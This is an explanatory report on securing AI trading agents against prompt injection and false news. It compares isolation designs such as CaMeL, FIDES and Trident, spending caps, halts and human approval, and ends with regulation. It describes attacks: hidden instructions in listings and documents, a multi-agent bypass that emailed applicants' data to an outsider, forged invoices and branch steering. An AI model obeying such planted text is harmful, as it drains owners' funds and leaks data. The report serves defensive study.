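| Did it harm anyone? | Demonstration; Microsoft says no customers were affected | Demonstration | Demonstration on invented data | Real attack; about 4,000 downloads, little known damage | Real theft from Grok's wallet; brokerage losses are hard to detect |

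## Separating the part that reads from the part that acts

In most of the attacks described so far, the model that read a stranger's text also chose the agent's next action. A designer can separate those two jobs so that a deceived model has no way to do harm. Every way of separating them takes some ability away from the agent, which for a trading agent is often the ability to react to news.

### Four simple designs

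A read-only agent has no tools for taking action. It reads the news and writes a report, and its owner places any orders. A planted instruction can then change only the report. This setup takes more of the owner's time, and it helps only if she checks surprising claims before trading on them. She also has to make sure that no other program acts on the report, as Bankrbot did on Grok's posts.

An agent can also keep its tools and read only trusted sources, such as the broker's prices and official filings, but it will then miss most news or learn of it late. *Trident* (2026), a design for protected agents, requires that no attacker can write to a source, and a source should count as trusted only if it meets that condition. An email inbox does not, even if the mail provider is reputable.

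Another option is to read in one session and act in a fresh one. This works only if very little passes between them, because a planted instruction can survive in a summary. A stricter version permanently removes the dangerous tools when the agent first reads untrusted text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that this is enough against injections that each trigger one tool call on a schedule fixed in advance. The proof doesn't cover a model that decides when to obey by inspecting a secret. Under this rule, a trading agent would have to place all its orders before opening its first news article.

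The last simple option is to remove the agent's outbound channel, as ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode does. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced this optional setting for organisations in February, and personal accounts began to get it in June. With the setting on, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request that could carry data to an attacker. The setting also disables Agent Mode, Deep Research and file downloads. OpenAI says most users don't need it.

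According to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, the setting does not keep injections out of what ChatGPT reads, and one in a stored page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. Data could still leak through connected apps, and the setting does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Willison (2026) welcomed the setting, which blocks the outbound part of his lethal trifecta.

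Lockdown Mode is a poor fit for trading. Stored pages may be out of date, and on personal accounts the mode blocks many of the actions ChatGPT could take in other apps. Administrators of company accounts can still allow chosen actions, which OpenAI ranks by the risk of leaking data. OpenAI rates an action in a trusted app as medium risk if only trusted people can see its effects. An order sent to a reputable broker arguably fits that description, although it could lose all the money in the account.

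### Two models, only one of which reads the text

In 2023, Willison proposed a design that keeps both the reading and the tools but gives them to different models. A *privileged* model has the tools and never reads untrusted text. A *quarantined* model reads the text and has no tools. Suppose a user asks an agent to email the owner of a holiday flat:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and asks the quarantined model to find the owner's email address in the listing.
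2. The quarantined model reads the listing and returns an address.
3. An ordinary program stores the address under a name such as VAR1, and tells the privileged model only that VAR1 now exists.
4. The privileged model calls the email tool with VAR1 as the recipient, and the program fills in the real address when it runs the call.

A hidden instruction in the listing may take over the quarantined model completely, but that model cannot call a tool, and the privileged model never receives the instruction. The attacker can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. The privileged model also has to plan without reading the listing, so if the listing says that the owner accepts only phone calls, the agent will send an email anyway.

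Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe this as one of six design patterns. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as those agents depend on the current class of language models. They therefore ask which restricted agents would still be useful, and apply the patterns to ten examples, including an email assistant and a program that screens CVs.

| Pattern | Restriction | What a stranger's text can still do |
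|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, but the agent cannot react to what it finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Change the contents of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the model misjudge that one document |
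| Dual model | The planning model handles untrusted values only by name | Change the values |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before it reads anything untrusted | Change the values the program works with |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request once it has served its purpose | Reach the model through the results, since this pattern guards against hostile users |

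### CaMeL: a fixed plan and a check on every value

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) is the best-known system of the "code, then execute" kind. Its privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a short Python program containing every tool call the task might need. A quarantined model summarises or extracts information from whatever the program fetches. Untrusted text cannot add a step to the program because the privileged model writes it before either model reads that text.

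A fixed program is not enough. If a user asks the agent to pay a plumber's invoice, the program reads the invoice, extracts the account number and sends the money. A forged invoice redirects the payment without changing any of those steps. CaMeL therefore runs the program in its own interpreter, which labels each value with its origin and who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, which might forbid payments to an account number taken from an untrusted document.

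The original evaluation used AgentDojo's simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two injections succeeded. In one, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a document said, a case CaMeL's designers consider outside the problem they set out to solve. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's text matching counted the quotation as a successful attack.

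CaMeL and similar systems complete fewer tasks, with losses of up to 30% on AgentDojo according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, it completed 67% of them with its policy checks off. With the checks on, it completed 38% and no attack succeeded.

Garby and colleagues also found errors in CaMeL's tracking of labels. For example, when a program inserted an untrusted value into longer text, the interpreter began to treat the value as trusted. Such mistakes are easy to make and hard to notice, so the team built an alternative agent whose label tracking comes with a computer-checked proof. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the same tasks. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks, and both failures came from a task in which the user asked it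 to follow payment instructions in a file.

### What the successors gain and what they cost

CaMeL's performance drops most when the agent must read data before it can decide what to do. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls a task *data-independent* if a single sequence of tool calls and a single final answer would solve it whatever the data contain. "Send my boss today's news" needs the same tool calls every day. "Sell if there is bad news" is *data-dependent*, because the right action depends on the news.

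Microsoft's FIDES lets the planning model open text that was hidden from it when it has to. From then on, the software treats everything the model does as influenced by untrusted content and blocks consequential actions. FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo when its policies were on, but a trading agent that opened an article could no longer trade on it. Kolluri and colleagues extended FIDES so that the user can endorse a text as trusted. A user who endorses an email containing ten tasks makes one decision instead of approving ten actions. This suits a message from a colleague better than a news story, because a trading agent's owner who endorses a story vouches for facts she usually can't check.

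How much a policy reduces task completion depends largely on how strict it is. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested two policies on the same software. Agents completed 33% of AgentDojo's tasks under FIDES's policy and 63% under one based on where each piece of data came from. Attacks succeeded at similar rates, 0.6% and 0.9%.

*Trident*, published in November 2026, uses three models: one plans, one reads untrusted text, and one writes the task's security policy from the user's request. The planner can receive information from untrusted text only as an answer from a fixed, finite list. Ordinary code counts how many bits each answer could convey. A yes-or-no answer counts as one bit, and a choice among *n* options counts as log₂ *n* bits. If the administrator allows β bits for answers and σ bits for signals such as "that call failed", an attacker can choose among at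 most 2^(β+σ) courses of action, whatever text they write.

*Trident* compared the systems on 45 new tasks, nearly all of which require the agent to let untrusted content shape its plan. The table shows results under attack when a simulated user approved every request.

| System | Tasks completed, GPT-4.1 | Attacks that worked, GPT-4.1 | Tasks completed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Attacks that worked, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
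|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.2% | 68.1% | 58.9% | 12.9% |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 0% | 8.8% | 0% |
| FIDES without approvals | 5.1% | 0.1% | 3.3% | 0% |
| FIDES with approvals | 36.6% | 6.5% | 75.2% | 6.0% |
| Trident | 54.2% | 4.1% | 64.4% | 3.4% |

CaMeL and FIDES without approvals were secure largely because they did so little. In almost half of CaMeL's runs with GPT-4.1, its policy blocked a harmless call because the call depended on untrusted data. When the simulated user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, no attack on Trident or on FIDES with approvals succeeded. Each task took Trident 34 seconds with GPT-4.1 and 96 with Sonnet, and cost 10 to 24 cents across the four models tested. Trident's developers also wrote the benchmark, so its results might be worse in an independent test.

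They used older models because the newest ones resist the standard attacks too well to reveal a difference. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that injections succeeded in 1.5% of runs against unprotected Claude Fable 5 and in none against GPT-5.5. Isolation therefore adds little to a strong model's score on a fixed set of attacks, but its protection doesn't depend on the model resisting new attacks.

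This separation works only if it covers every route from the untrusted text to a tool. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each agent in a team its own copy of CaMeL, then planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The coordinating agent never read the instruction, but it pasted a summary containing the instruction into a request to the agent that sent messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. A research agent that writes to a trading agent in plain English creates the same gap. The researchers closed the gap by sending instructions and data through separate channels, which reduced attack success across five models from 0.2% to zero. On a second benchmark, CaMeL reduced the two strongest models' task completion by 13 percentage points, and the separate channels reduced it by less than one more.

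*INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL and another system to agents that work through a computer's command line. Neither adaptation clearly reduced attack success, which is a reason not to rely on a design's name. The paper limits this finding to its own versions of the two systems.

### A trading agent built this way

Suppose an owner wants an agent to trade the shares of 50 large companies on the news. A reader model with no tools and no memory receives one article at a time. It may return only three things:

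- **A stock symbol**, from the list of 50.
- **An event type**, from a list of eight, such as "profit warning", "takeover offer" or "no event".
- **A source**, from a list of ten news services.

Ordinary code then discards any answer that isn't on the lists and looks up the event in a table of rules that the owner wrote. After a profit warning, the code may sell any shares the account holds in that company. After a takeover offer, it may buy €200 worth. The code sets the size of the order, adds the account number and sends the order to the broker.

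Suppose an article contains a hidden instruction to send the account's money to a stranger, and the reader model follows it. If the model tries to return the stranger's account number, the code discards the answer because no field can hold one. If it returns three valid entries instead, the code can only place an order that the owner's table allows. The program has no function for transferring money. The fourth of the five conditions for harm is therefore false for this attack, whether or not the reader model can resist injection.

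The reader can give 50 × 8 × 10 = 4,000 different answers by *Trident*'s method of counting, or just under 12 bits. The owner could in principle check what the code would do with each one. She could not do that if the reader also returned a one-sentence explanation. If a second model with tools read that sentence, the hidden instruction could again reach a model that can act.

The restrictions make the agent cruder. It ignores any event that isn't on its list, and a badly drawn list can make it trade the wrong way. Wang and Saxena surveyed about 130 kinds of event that move share prices. A company's shares typically rise by 16% when it receives a takeover offer, but fall by 9% to 14% if the authorities block the takeover. An agent with a single category for takeover news would buy in both cases. It also can't tell a mild profit warning from a disastrous one unless the owner adds a category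 for each.

### Why isolation cannot stop a false report

Suppose the article contains no instruction but falsely states that one of the 50 companies has issued a profit warning. The reader correctly returns the symbol, "profit warning" and the source. The code finds the rule and sells the shares. The attacker has caused a trade even though every part worked as designed.

*Trident* has the same limit. It does not check whether content is true, so a false answer of a permitted type reaches the planner, and a single bit can be enough to select a harmful action. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, calls this *branch steering*. The program already contains a dangerous path, perhaps for good reason, and the attacker supplies a false fact that makes the agent take it. In the paper's example, the false fact is a fake button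 on a web page.

A designer can fix in advance which web requests and tool calls each branch may make. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), this defence blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks in four benchmarks. It works when the attacker needs a branch to do something its designer did not intend, but not when the attacker wants an intended action, such as the trading agent selling after a profit warning.

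*Trident*'s formula shows why no better design of this kind will solve the problem. If both budgets are zero, an attacker can choose among only 2⁰ = 1 courses of action, so the agent places the same orders whatever the news says, true or false. For the news to be useful, it must supply at least one bit, such as "sell" or "hold", and one bit is enough for a false report to change the agent's orders.

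The fixed list of events doesn't help much, because it tends to include the kinds of events that make the most effective lies. In Wang and Saxena's tests, invented regulatory and governance news worked best, and vague claims about a company's momentum worked least well. An owner drawing up a list would naturally include regulatory and governance news and leave out the vague claims. But definite events are also the easiest to check.

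### Checking the source and the claim

The reader's third answer, the source, comes only from the article's own text, and a forum post can credit a news agency that never ran the story. The code should therefore record which connection delivered the text and ignore the reader's answer if the two don't match. This *source authentication* defeats simple impersonation, but not a hijacked account like the Associated Press's in 2013. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic trading systems and found none that both verifies where a story came from and compares it with other outlets.

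A stronger method is to use the article only as a tip and get the fact from a source the attacker can't write to. *Trident* does this for payments by letting an email indicate which supplier to pay but taking the account number from the company's own records. Likewise, when an article reports a profit warning, a trading agent's code could look for the company's official announcement and block the trade if there isn't one. The method fails for events with no immediate official record, such as an arrest or an explosion, and for companies that lie in their own filings.

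For those events, the owner can require *corroboration*, meaning a second source that reports the same thing. How much this helps depends on whether the second source found out for itself. Let *p* be the chance that an outlet publishes a given false story by its own mistake, and *c* the chance that the second outlet simply copies the first. Then

P(both publish it) = *p* × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*]

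If *p* is 1% and the outlets never copy each other, both will publish the story once in 10,000 cases. If the second copies the first 90% of the time, the figure rises to about 0.9%, so the second source adds almost nothing. News sites often reprint the same agency report or quote the same post, so an agent should count origins rather than outlets. This is difficult because a site may copy a story without crediting it, and an attacker can post the same claim from several accounts. Wang and Saxena suggest requiring agreement between independent feeds, but this remains untested.

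A fall in the share price is weaker confirmation of the story than it seems, because other agents may have caused it by selling when they believed the false story. An agent that treats the fall as evidence will sell too.

Checking also takes time, and the price may already reflect the news when a second report arrives. Whether to wait depends on the stakes. Let *q* be the chance that an unconfirmed report is false, *G* the extra profit from acting at once on a true one, and *L* the loss from acting on a false one. If waiting would reveal the truth, acting at once pays on average only when

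(1 − *q*) × *G* > *q* × *L*

If the gain is €10 and the loss is €40, the owner should wait whenever she thinks the chance of a false report is above 20%. Past news is a poor guide to that chance, because attackers choose when to publish and which companies to write about. An owner who holds shares for months loses almost nothing by waiting, because *G*, her gain from acting in the first few minutes, is close to zero.

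## Limiting losses with checks outside the model

Source checks will miss some false reports, and an agent that trades on breaking news can't wait long for confirmation. It also can't avoid either condition of the two-condition test, because it has to read text that strangers can influence and be able to place orders. Its owner can still limit losses by having ordinary code refuse or shrink the orders that a deceived model requests, though this doesn't make the agent harder to fool.

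### What puts a limit outside the model

An instruction never to spend more than $500 is only text in the model's input, and planted text can compete with it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends limits on tools and actions that nothing in the input can override. In practice, the model proposes an order, and a separate program checks it against the owner's rules before the order reaches the broker or the blockchain. CryptoSlate suggests checking the recipient, asset, amount and timing, among other things. If any check fails, the program should stop the transaction or send it to a person.

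The program also needs data that an attacker can't change. Wang and Saxena advise calculating losses from the broker's or exchange's own data rather than from text the model has read. In the *TradeTrap* tests, the agent that lost 61% was working from a falsified record of its holdings, so a loss limit calculated from that record would also have been wrong.

Finally, the agent must not be able to change the rules. If it can use a tool to raise its own spending limit, the limit depends on the model again.

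### Caps, allowlists and separate funds

| Control | Loss it limits | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on each order | The loss from one bad order | The agent places many orders |
| Daily cap | The loss from one day's orders | The losses continue every day until someone notices |
| Recipient allowlist | Transfers to strangers | Someone else can add to the list, or an approved recipient is dishonest |
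| Asset allowlist | Losses in assets that are easy to manipulate or hard to sell | The false report concerns an approved asset |
| Separate funding | Everything the agent can lose | The account can borrow, or refills itself from another account |
| Automatic halt | Losses from further orders after a shock | The losses build up too slowly to trigger it |
| Human approval | Any action the reviewer would recognise as wrong | The action looks normal, or the reviewer doesn't look |

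A cap has to apply to the money at risk, which can exceed the size of the order. Someone who buys $500 of shares with her own money can lose at most $500, but if she sells $500 of borrowed shares she can lose much more, because the price of buying them back has no upper limit.

Caps also limit good trades. An agent limited to three $500 orders a day needs seven days to sell $10,000 of shares after genuine bad news. The owner could exempt sales from the cap, but then a false report could make the agent sell everything. A reasonable compromise is to cap only the agent, so the owner can still sell any amount through the broker's app.

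An asset allowlist mainly reduces how much of each order the owner loses. An attacker needs more money to move the price of a large company's shares, and the owner can usually sell them close to the last price.

Funding the agent from a separate account is the simplest limit and probably the most dependable, because the agent can't spend more than the balance, however many orders it places. This limit fails if the owner sets up automatic top-ups or connects the agent to another service that can reach her main account.

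### A $10,000 account

Suppose an account holds $10,000 in cash, and an attacker controls everything its agent does. The agent can't borrow or trade options. Each manipulated purchase loses 10% of its value before the owner gets out, and trading costs are zero. Code outside the model enforces the limits, and orders and transfers count towards the same daily total. The worst loss in a day is then

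loss = number of transactions × largest transaction × proportion lost

| What the agent can do | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Place one order of any size | 1 × $10,000 × 10% | $1,000 |
| Place three orders a day of up to $500 | 3 × $500 × 10% | $150 a day |
| Send three transfers a day of up to $500 to anyone | 3 × $500 × 100% | $1,500 a day |
| Place the same three orders, but transfer money only to approved recipients | 3 × $500 × 10% | $150 a day, and nothing to strangers |

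The same caps allow ten times the loss when the agent can send money out, because the owner gets nothing in return. An agent that only needs to trade should have no transfer tool. If an agent must make transfers, the allowlist matters more than the exact size of the cap.

The 10% fall is only an assumption. If the shares fell by 40%, as in the earlier example of a false rumour, the three capped orders would lose $600. At most, they could lose the $1,500 they cost. Without a cap, the owner could lose more than $1,000 in a day. If the agent sold the shares and put all the money into another bad purchase, then did the same once more, losing 10% each time, the account would fall to $7,290.

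The total loss also depends on how quickly the owner notices. After five days, the owner would have lost $750 to the capped orders or $7,500 to the unrestricted transfers. The transfers would empty the account on the seventh day. If the owner had given the agent a separate account with only $2,000, the transfers would empty that account on the second day, but the other $8,000 would be safe.

### Halts that need no model call

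A halt is a rule in ordinary code that stops new orders when, for example, the price falls suddenly or the account takes a large loss. It shouldn't wait for the model, which may be slow or already manipulated. Wang and Saxena recommend separating a "thinking path", where models analyse and debate, from a "fast path" that freezes new orders and cancels non-essential open ones.

A halt prevents further bad orders but doesn't undo earlier ones. Shares the agent already holds can keep falling, and money it has transferred is gone. A lower threshold for halting will reduce losses but will also stop the agent on ordinary days.

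The owner should also be able to stop the agent herself, as Robinhood customers can by disconnecting it. Wang and Saxena cite a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of US banks lacked either kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting the models' failures.

### What human approval can catch

The Rule of Two requires supervision for an agent that has all three of the properties it lists. Meta still prefers to supervise through human approval and conventional software controls. How much approval helps depends partly on what the reviewer sees. A request to send $500 to an unknown account is suspicious in itself, but a request to buy $500 of a well-known share looks the same whether the news behind it is true or false.

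To judge the purchase, the owner needs to see the report, where it came from and whether anyone has confirmed it. Ordinary code should show where the report came from, because a deceived model's explanation will probably repeat the false story.

Users may also approve requests out of habit. The Frontier Model Forum warns that some users ignore approval requests or click through them, which can create "the illusion of oversight". Neither the Forum nor Meta says how often this happens. In the *Trident* tests, a few attacks got past a simulated user who approved everything, but none got past one who rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. Real reviewers are probably somewhere between the two, though those who choose "Always Allow" provide no more protection than the simulated user who approved everything.

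Approval also takes time. If each review takes a minute, three orders a day are manageable, but 200 would take more than three hours. The Forum considers it impractical to review every output from a team of agents working in parallel. In *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as a deputy governor of the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) said that relying on a human for every agent action "is unlikely to be realistic".

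Approval is therefore best kept for rare and serious actions, such as paying a new recipient, raising a limit or placing an unusually large order. Caps can cover routine orders. CryptoSlate suggests that the agent only draft transactions, which the owner then approves in a separate wallet that the agent can't access. Meta is researching oversight agents that could replace some human approvals. An oversight agent would be faster than a person, but a false story that misleads the trading agent may also mislead the oversight agent if it reads the same story.

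UK financial firms still mostly keep people in control or restrict what agents can do. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports an October survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). About 80% of firms used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Firms could report more than one kind of use.

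### What academic designs leave out

Published trading agents rarely include these controls. In their FARSIGHT study, Wang and Saxena rated 15 academic designs based on the papers describing them, then checked the code for the seven that had released it. No paper combined source records with cross-checking or described a halt that works without a model call. None of the seven programs enforced a loss limit outside the model.

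Some designs lack such limits in their code, even though they appear to have them. In TradingAgents, the model fills in the stop-loss, a price at which to sell and avoid further losses, as a field in its report. FinAgent's code includes a stop-loss strategy that the program never uses. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the released code contains neither.

By default, ContestTrade and FinRobot run code written by the model on the owner's computer without a sandbox. The model may therefore be able to change any spending limit stored on that computer, so a limit enforced by the broker would be safer.

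The audit has weaknesses. A control missing from a paper may still exist in a running system. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did much of the code review, and its three runs agreed on 56 of 63 ratings. The seven programs are research prototypes that can't place real orders, so anyone who connects one to a real account will have to add the limits.

### A fake headline in a simulated market

Limits on individual agents may also protect the market. Wang and Saxena's simulated market ran for an hour and had one stock with a true value of $100. Each agent managed 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, based on how one of three real models had responded to similar prices and news. Ten minutes in, the simulation introduced a fake headline about regulators investigating the company.

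Without any agents, the headline lowered the price by 0.1%. The researchers counted a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. With agents that followed DeepSeek V4 Flash's decisions, this happened in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 92% with 200, and every run with 300 or more. With 400 agents, the average fall was 9.6%. The price recovered within minutes, but the agents had already sold most of their owners' shares at a low price, and the owners lost 5.2% of their holdings.

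US exchanges automatically pause trading in a large stock when its price moves suddenly. In the simulated version, the price could not move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes, and trading paused if the price stayed at that limit for 15 seconds. Trading never paused in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents, because their orders arrived over about four minutes and the average fell along with the price.

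The researchers then gave every agent one or more of three controls:

- **A freeze:** new orders stop for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute.
- **Hard limits:** no agent can hold more than 300 shares, and an agent that has lost 3% of a full position stops trading.
- **A second source:** agents ignore a headline until another source confirms it.

They also tested a crash started by a large outside seller, whose sales alone pushed the price down by 9.2%. The table shows the average deepest price fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

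| Controls | Fake headline | Crash started by a large seller |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 9.2% |

The freeze and hard limits prevented the agents from causing a crash or making one worse. Checking a second source worked better against the headline, but it did nothing in the other crash because the agents were reacting to the price. When the check failed for half of the 400 agents, the headline still caused a crash in 88% of runs, unless the freeze and hard limits were also on.

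In this test, an agent that reached its loss limit stopped trading but kept its shares. When the researchers switched to a stop-loss that sold the shares, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. Each round of sales pushed more agents past the same 3% threshold. A stop-loss may suit a single owner, whose sale barely moves the price, but stop-losses become dangerous when many agents use similar ones.

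The freeze sometimes stopped trading unnecessarily. In an hour without any shock, it halted trading an average of 0.6 times for the DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times for agents based on Gemini 3.5 Flash. When the bad news was true and the stock's real value fell by 8%, the freeze didn't trap owners in a falling stock. Agents without controls pushed the price well below the new value, and their owners did worse than if they had held their shares.

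### The assumptions behind the crash

The 400 agents together managed 120,000 shares. When one seller sold that many shares gradually over ten minutes, the price fell by only 2.6%. The agents did more damage because each sold all its shares in a single order, and most of the orders arrived within four minutes.

Changing either assumption made a crash less likely. When agents split each sale into four orders, 200 agents never caused a crash, but 400 always did. Varying how often the agents made decisions also helped, as described earlier. When the headline reached only half of the agents, 200 were again too few to cause a crash and 400 were enough.

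The simulated stock is also thinly traded. In a market five times deeper, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash every time. That is about 1% of the agentic accounts Robinhood reported in September, but all 1,500 would have to hold the same stock and react to the same headline. Real customers own many different shares, so such a crash is much less likely than it might seem from the percentage.

Some simplifications make the simulated market steadier than a real one. Its other traders always know that the stock is worth $100 and buy when the price falls below that, whereas real traders might not know whether the story was true. Other simplifications make the market less steady, such as having nobody deny the story. The figures are therefore a poor forecast of how many agents would crash a real stock.

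The results for the controls also assume that every agent has them. An owner who adds a freeze only to her own agent can keep it from selling near the bottom, but the other 399 can still cause the fall.

### Who bears the loss

Under brokers' current terms, the customer bears the losses from a connected agent's trades. Miczulski's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* reports that Robinhood classifies these agents as third-party tools that it doesn't control, supervise or audit. These terms don't determine what the law requires of a broker.

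According to Wang and Saxena, Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires US brokers to block orders above preset credit or capital limits. The duty falls on the broker, so the rule probably covers an order from a customer's own agent just as it covers one she typed. But it offers her little protection. If a false headline prompts her agent to place a $10,000 order from a $10,000 account, the order is within her means, and the rule gives the broker no reason to check what prompted it. An agent that sends crypto from its own wallet doesn't go through a broker.

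The European Union's RTS 6 goes further by requiring algorithmic traders to check orders before sending them and to be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately. However, it is aimed at investment firms, so it is unlikely to apply to a private customer who connects an agent to her account.

On 23 June 2026, seven Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent 13 questions to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, and requested answers by 31 July. In the letter, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), they asked whether the SEC had required or recommended controls such as funding limits, order-size limits and trade approvals. They also asked whether using a third-party agent changes or removes any of the broker's legal duties, what liability AI developers bear, and whether the SEC had assessed the risks of prompt injection, manipulated information and social media rumours.

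The SEC does not seem to have replied publicly. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no response by 13 August, and no later one is known. The post notes that such a letter is a request the SEC can ignore, and that any reply might go to the lawmakers privately.

Atkins had already addressed AI agents in a speech in May. According to elmerdata.ai, he said that regulated firms remain responsible for the results of the tools they deploy. It is much less clear how this applies when one company supplies the model, another holds the account and the customer connects them than when a broker builds the agent itself. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, Atkins (2026) also pointed to the SEC's flexible treatment of electronic trading in the 1990s as a good example, so he may be reluctant to introduce strict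 rules quickly.

The brokerage regulator FINRA wants brokers to tighten their controls on AI going into 2027, Almazora (2026) reported on 7 December in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*. Tighter controls could help customers, but they wouldn't by themselves entitle anyone to compensation.

### The Bank of England's warning

The Bank of England is more concerned with the whole market than with individual losses. Its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) calls for further work on agents in payments and financial markets. In her June speech, Breeden warned that agents that respond similarly to the same triggers could make markets more volatile in a crisis. She added that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

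Breeden asked whether markets need circuit breakers or kill switches that could limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She raised this as a research question, not a proposed rule. Seers (2026) reported the speech as a change of position after years of officials insisting that existing frameworks were sufficient. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, a pause based on recent average prices never started after a fake headline, which suggests that the design of any such switch would matter a great deal.

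*Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported in November that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, was worried that trading agents could collude as well as increase volatility. That month's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (Bank of England, 2026) called for robust access controls and monitoring because recent incidents had shown that agents can act against the aims of their developers and users.

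British regulators have not settled who should pay, either. Business Quarter reports that the committee identified open questions about liability and compensation when an automated transaction goes wrong. It also reports that financial institutions will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. The FCA's *The Mills Review* predicts that consumers will soon have agents acting for them, but says this doesn't mean regulators should "rush to write rules". Until regulators write those rules, an owner should set her agent's limits assuming that nobody will refund a bad trade.
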